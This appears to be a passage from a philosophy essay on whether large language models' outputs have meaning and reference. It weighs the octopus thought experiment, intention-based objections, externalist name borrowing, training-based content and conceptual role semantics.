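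Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anything. On Twin Earth, outside facts determine which of two liquids a word refers to, whereas the ant's track refers to nothing, because nothing suitable connects it with Churchill. People who think language models' outputs are meaningless think those outputs are like the track.

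### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an argument for this in 2020, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself, without knowing that any signal stands for a coconut or a tree.

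Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when someone asked about objects it had never perceived, for instance how to build a coconut catapult. Language models also learn from signals alone, and they now answer such questions sensibly, so the argument's prediction about performance has not held up. But someone can still claim that the octopus's messages would mean nothing even if the castaways never noticed the switch.

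Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this claim with an example that Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so every word leads only to more words and never to a thing. The example shows how hard it would be to learn what the words mean, but not that they mean nothing, since a definition is still meaningful when a reader copies it out without understanding it.

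### Does meaning require intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs about what it means.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support step 1 with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally take her to mean that. But what she said still seems to be false, so her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker must somehow latch on to the conventions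 of one of them. She can do this without thinking about conventions, just as a child can have the required intentions without being able to describe them.

The story shows that an intention can select one of the meanings a word already has, but not that a word has no meaning unless someone selects one. An automatic sign at a station has no intentions, but when it announces that a train is late, passengers do not think the announcement is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace its meaning to the people who programmed the sign, but nobody wrote a model's sentences in advance.

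For step 2, they point out that tokens often don't match meaningful units, that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it refers to, and that a transformer could just as well have learned from protein sequences. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about those places. They argue that a model has no memories of the places, only of which tokens occur together.

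This description leaves out most of what happens between input and output. "Bat" starts with the same vector in every context, but attention then revises it. And Claude's use of Texas features to get from Dallas to Austin looks more like recalling a fact about a place than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. They can reply that vectors are open to many interpretations, so nothing inside the model makes a feature be about Texas. That may be true, but nothing inside the Englishman's head makes his word be about H₂O either. If outside facts can fix what his word refers to, they may also be able to fix what the model's words refer to.

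Hattiangadi and Schoubye also ask us to imagine that a model's training text came from speakers of English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, the model would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. However, the statistics would stay the same only in very unusual circumstances. If "dog" in English\* meant *cat* and the other words kept their meanings, its speakers would write that dogs purr, and their texts would soon differ from ours. They would produce the same texts only if the things around them were related to one another in the same way as the things we write about, as on Twin Earth.

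If a model's outputs mean nothing, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. The reader chooses the animal because she is more likely to learn something that way. This explains how people learn from chatbots, but it oddly implies that when a chatbot gets the capital of Australia wrong, its answer is false only as readers interpret it, because the answer itself means nothing.

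### Words borrowed from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. His claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Luke's beliefs could not have picked Peano out, since his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he took it over from people whose use of it leads back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their "Peano" would not refer to him, because it would have no such history.

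A model trained on the sentence Luke read has also taken the name from that community. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model receives only shapes. The shapes have a history of use, and speakers needn't know this history for their words to refer. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they rely on experts to say which trees are elms. Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. They leave that question open and do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

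The main obstacle is again intention. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam had a similar requirement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that externalism doesn't help language models, because it requires intentions that the models lack.

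Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention, since developers build models to continue the patterns of earlier use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, partly because people can refer to something involuntarily. Borg (2025) holds that causal links to earlier speakers are enough to give a model's words their standard meanings. Koch's reply seems good for ordinary cases. Kripke's condition is meant to distinguish continuing an old use from starting a new one, and a model that writes about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow is clearly continuing the old one.

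Ambiguous words are harder, because the community gives them several meanings without settling which one a particular use has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If the name refers to whoever is the main source of the information a model associates with it, it may refer to a famous boxer even when the model is giving a customer called Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to looking for a single source for every use of a name. But the score came from the customer's file, which was in the model's prompt, and that is a reason to think this use refers to him. A word's history may therefore determine its possible meanings, while the context and how the model uses it determine which one applies. If so, interpretability can help identify what a word means in a model's output even if externalism is true.

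Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply by thought. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that he has joined our community and is referring to Peano. Izzy has had no more contact with coconuts than the octopus has, yet we readily accept that he could write about them, probably because he is human and we assume he means something by his messages. So if the octopus's messages are meaningless, the reason can't just be that it has never touched a coconut.

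### Names that a model invents

Borrowing from earlier speakers can't explain the meaning of every word a model uses. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters, calls the left tower "Morrow" and then writes that Morrow has two windows. Nobody has used the name for this tower before.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024 for their own view, *bibliotechnism*, on which models resemble libraries and photocopiers. A photocopied page means something because the original did, even though the photocopier intends nothing. They hold that a model's text likewise inherits its meaning from the human text the model learned from. "Morrow" can't inherit its reference in this way. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it, and that these can include an intention to name the tower.

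This would solve the problem, but it gives up the main attraction of the photocopier comparison, which was that a model's text could have meaning without the model having mental states. It also contradicts step 2 of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, so anyone who accepts this solution can answer them directly. Pepp suggests more modestly that a model might have an object "in mind" in a basic way that requires no beliefs. Researchers could look for evidence of this by changing the activations that encode the left tower. If the model's later statements about Morrow changed to match, the name would at least be connected to the drawing.

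### Content that comes from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière start with a model's internal states instead of its words. They hold that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through a process of selection. On their historical view of functions, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it.

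The first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and depend on other people's words to think about it.

The second condition is harder. A model trained only to predict the next token succeeds if it predicts the text correctly, whether or not the text is true. Later training can change this. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers only for accuracy. A model is asked which metal is liquid at room temperature and answers "mercury" once and "tin" once. The judges prefer "mercury", and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make "mercury" more probable and "tin" less probable. After many such comparisons, some internal states persist because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states now have the function of carrying that information.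 If the model later answers "tin", something in it has failed to perform its function, so the model can misrepresent the world as well as represent it.

This is why they think later training matters more than a camera or a body. A camera gives a model more input, but learning which pixels go with which words need not involve any standard that depends on how things are. In the 2023 version of their paper, they discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and conclude that it has no obvious way of acquiring such a standard. Attaching a language model to a robot merely to turn spoken requests into commands doesn't help either, because a separate system moves the robot.

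A body can matter to what a model means if the training makes use of it. In 2020, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax and rewarded it if it picked up the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a post for the Brains Blog that the training of some recent robots links perception, action and success in a similar way.

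One objection is that the judges reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. If they all share a mistake, training will favour states that help the model repeat it, so perhaps the states' only function is to satisfy the judges. The objection is weaker when a computer judges the output, for example by running a program the model has written. Even when the judges are human, they prefer "mercury" partly because mercury is liquid at room temperature.

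The account also makes meaning depend on history to a surprising degree. If a faulty machine produced by chance the same parameters as a trained model, the accidental model would answer every question in the same way, and no examination of the two could tell them apart. Yet on this account none of the accidental model's states would be about anything, because no process had selected them.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) describe the dependence on human beings more critically in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that models get around the problem of connecting symbols with the world, instead of solving it, by using text that people have already connected with the world. They even define a model's success by comparison with people. For a user in situation h, an answer is sound if

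P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Everything the user can read in the answer must be something a suitably idealised person could have learned from reliable human content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept most of this. They distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has any, and the uranium example shows that second-hand meaning can be real. They concede that people depend on others for the meaning of only some of their words, whereas a model trained on text depends on others for the meaning of all of them. That difference is large, but it doesn't imply that the model's words mean nothing.

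### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and "justice" doesn't stand for anything we could point to. To understand either, we need to know how it relates to ideas such as energy or fairness. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations, so a model could learn them without seeing or touching anything. If this *conceptual role* theory is right, we can learn much more about meaning from a model's internals, because they would contain the relations that constitute it.

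The word "and" illustrates the theory. Someone who uses it correctly is disposed to infer "A and B" from "A" and "B" together, and to infer each of them separately from "A and B". Many philosophers would say that using the word this way is all there is to meaning *and* by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Its structure doesn't determine which it computes, or whether it stands for anything at all. A model's "and" is part of a far richer network, which rules out many interpretations. But the twin networks show that even the whole network doesn't fix what "water" refers to.

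Ned Block helped to develop the theory, but according to Millière and Buckner, he questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. His version of the theory also included the links from the senses to thought and from thought to action, and a model that only takes in and produces text has nothing straightforwardly like these. Another well-known difficulty is that if every connection between concepts affects meaning, any change in someone's beliefs changes the meaning of all their words. A girl who learns that axolotls can regrow their legs would then mean something new by "amphibian", and she and her teacher could hardly ever mean the same thing by a word.

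Millière and Buckner's own main worry is that a model may have learned only which words go together, without making the inferences that give a concept its role. Interpretability can help test this. The circuit that processes an argument's form regardless of its subject is some evidence that words such as "all" play a logical role in the models that have it. One can also combine the two views and say that a word's meaning comes partly from its role and partly from its connections to things outside the model. Findings about internals would then bear directly on only the first part.

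### Meaningful text and the understanding of its producer

A tourist who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a phrasebook can ask where the station is without knowing which word means "station". A passer-by can answer him because the sentence has its usual meaning in Finnish. Similarly, the man in Searle's room hands out meaningful Chinese that he does not understand. Even Luke, who understands English, knows almost nothing about the man he is referring to.

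Most philosophers who argue that models' outputs have meaning do not claim that models understand them. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the question of understanding, though they think that having states about the world is unlikely to be enough for it. Borg grants that a model's words have their standard meanings, but denies that the model has conscious understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that a model's words can refer without the model intending to assert, clarify or persuade. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask mainly whether a model's internal states represent the world, which they distinguish from questions about the text it produces.

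Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, it wouldn't follow that the model understood nothing. After a stroke, some people produce strings of words that make no sense, yet follow much of what others say to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against understanding therefore has to rest on their claim that models have no beliefs about what words mean, rather than on their conclusion about outputs.

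If a model's words have their ordinary English meanings, its answer to the tenant with the axolotl means that the lease forbids her pet, and she can check this against the clause. To find out whether the model understood the lease, she still has to ask it about the goldfish.

Under externalism, understanding may also depend less on facts outside the model than meaning does. The networks on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different liquids, but they would explain equally well why ice floats or what happens to a kettle left on the stove. If understanding a subject means seeing how its facts connect, or being able to handle new cases correctly, it is hard to believe that one network understands its liquid better than the other.
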